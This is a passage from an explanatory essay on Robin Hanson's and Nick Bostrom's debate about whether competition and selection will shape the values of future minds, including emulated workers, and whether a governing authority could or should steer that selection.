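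The music lovers' share of the world's wealth therefore shrinks if they pay for choirs, but without their money there are no choirs. How much they lose by paying depends on what they want. Suppose a clan earns 10 per cent a period and spends 1 per cent of its wealth on choirs, while an equally rich rival earns the same and spends nothing. Over 100 periods the clan's share of their combined wealth shrinks as fast as the line with the 1 per cent handicap did, from a half to about 27 per cent. But the clan's wealth keeps growing, and by then it has spent about 570 times its original wealth on the music it wanted, while the rival has bought none.

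Likewise, as long as the economy grows this fast, bridge-builders whose share is shrinking can still build more bridges each period. Hanson's warning is much more serious once growth stops, because a shrinking share then means less to spend.

Hanson also expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply know that they want more descendants, because a clear goal works better than old instincts when conditions vary. People today have a mix of habits and desires, few of which aim directly at reproduction. As Bostrom points out, a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly any men want to.

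This prediction seems less likely to hold for emulated workers, because employers decide how many copies to order. A lawyer who agrees to every order is copied as often as one who longs for descendants. A direct desire for descendants might give an advantage to whoever manages a line's training and savings, but a manager who wanted to pay for choirs later could do the same things. Hanson's prediction starts from the premise that selection favours values that produce roughly the same behaviour as a desire for descendants in the environments where selection takes place. For emulated workers, a willingness to accept every order might produce similar enough behaviour, and selection would then not replace it with the desire itself.

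One reader objected that evolutionary success depends on relatives as well as descendants, and that what counts in future will depend on how reproduction works. The same reader was not alarmed by the prediction, because natural selection also gave us the instincts we like. Another compared future minds to territorial animals. Most minds might care mainly about copying themselves, while a few that cared mainly about holding territory owned most of the resources. In an emulation economy, the most common values among workers could similarly be quite different from those of the owners, who would decide how to spend most of the wealth.

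Hanson added to the post that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values. He thought the conditions for such an outcome might be hard to maintain for long, and that the outcome might drift. The only other way out he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens, and would risk slow decay. He thinks these drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

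Bostrom's proposal is less drastic, because laws and taxes would change which traits succeed while competition continued. He denies that this would help the unfit, since a society's rules partly determine who is fit. But Hanson argues that if a government controls who may reproduce, selection will favour people who are good at winning its approval. If it taxed unfeeling modules, for example, firms could gain by persuading officials that their modules had feelings. Bostrom accepts that the authority enforcing such rules would have to regulate its own internal affairs so closely that nobody could overturn its basic rules. Carlsmith finds this kind of control frightening, because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation, but he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of it.
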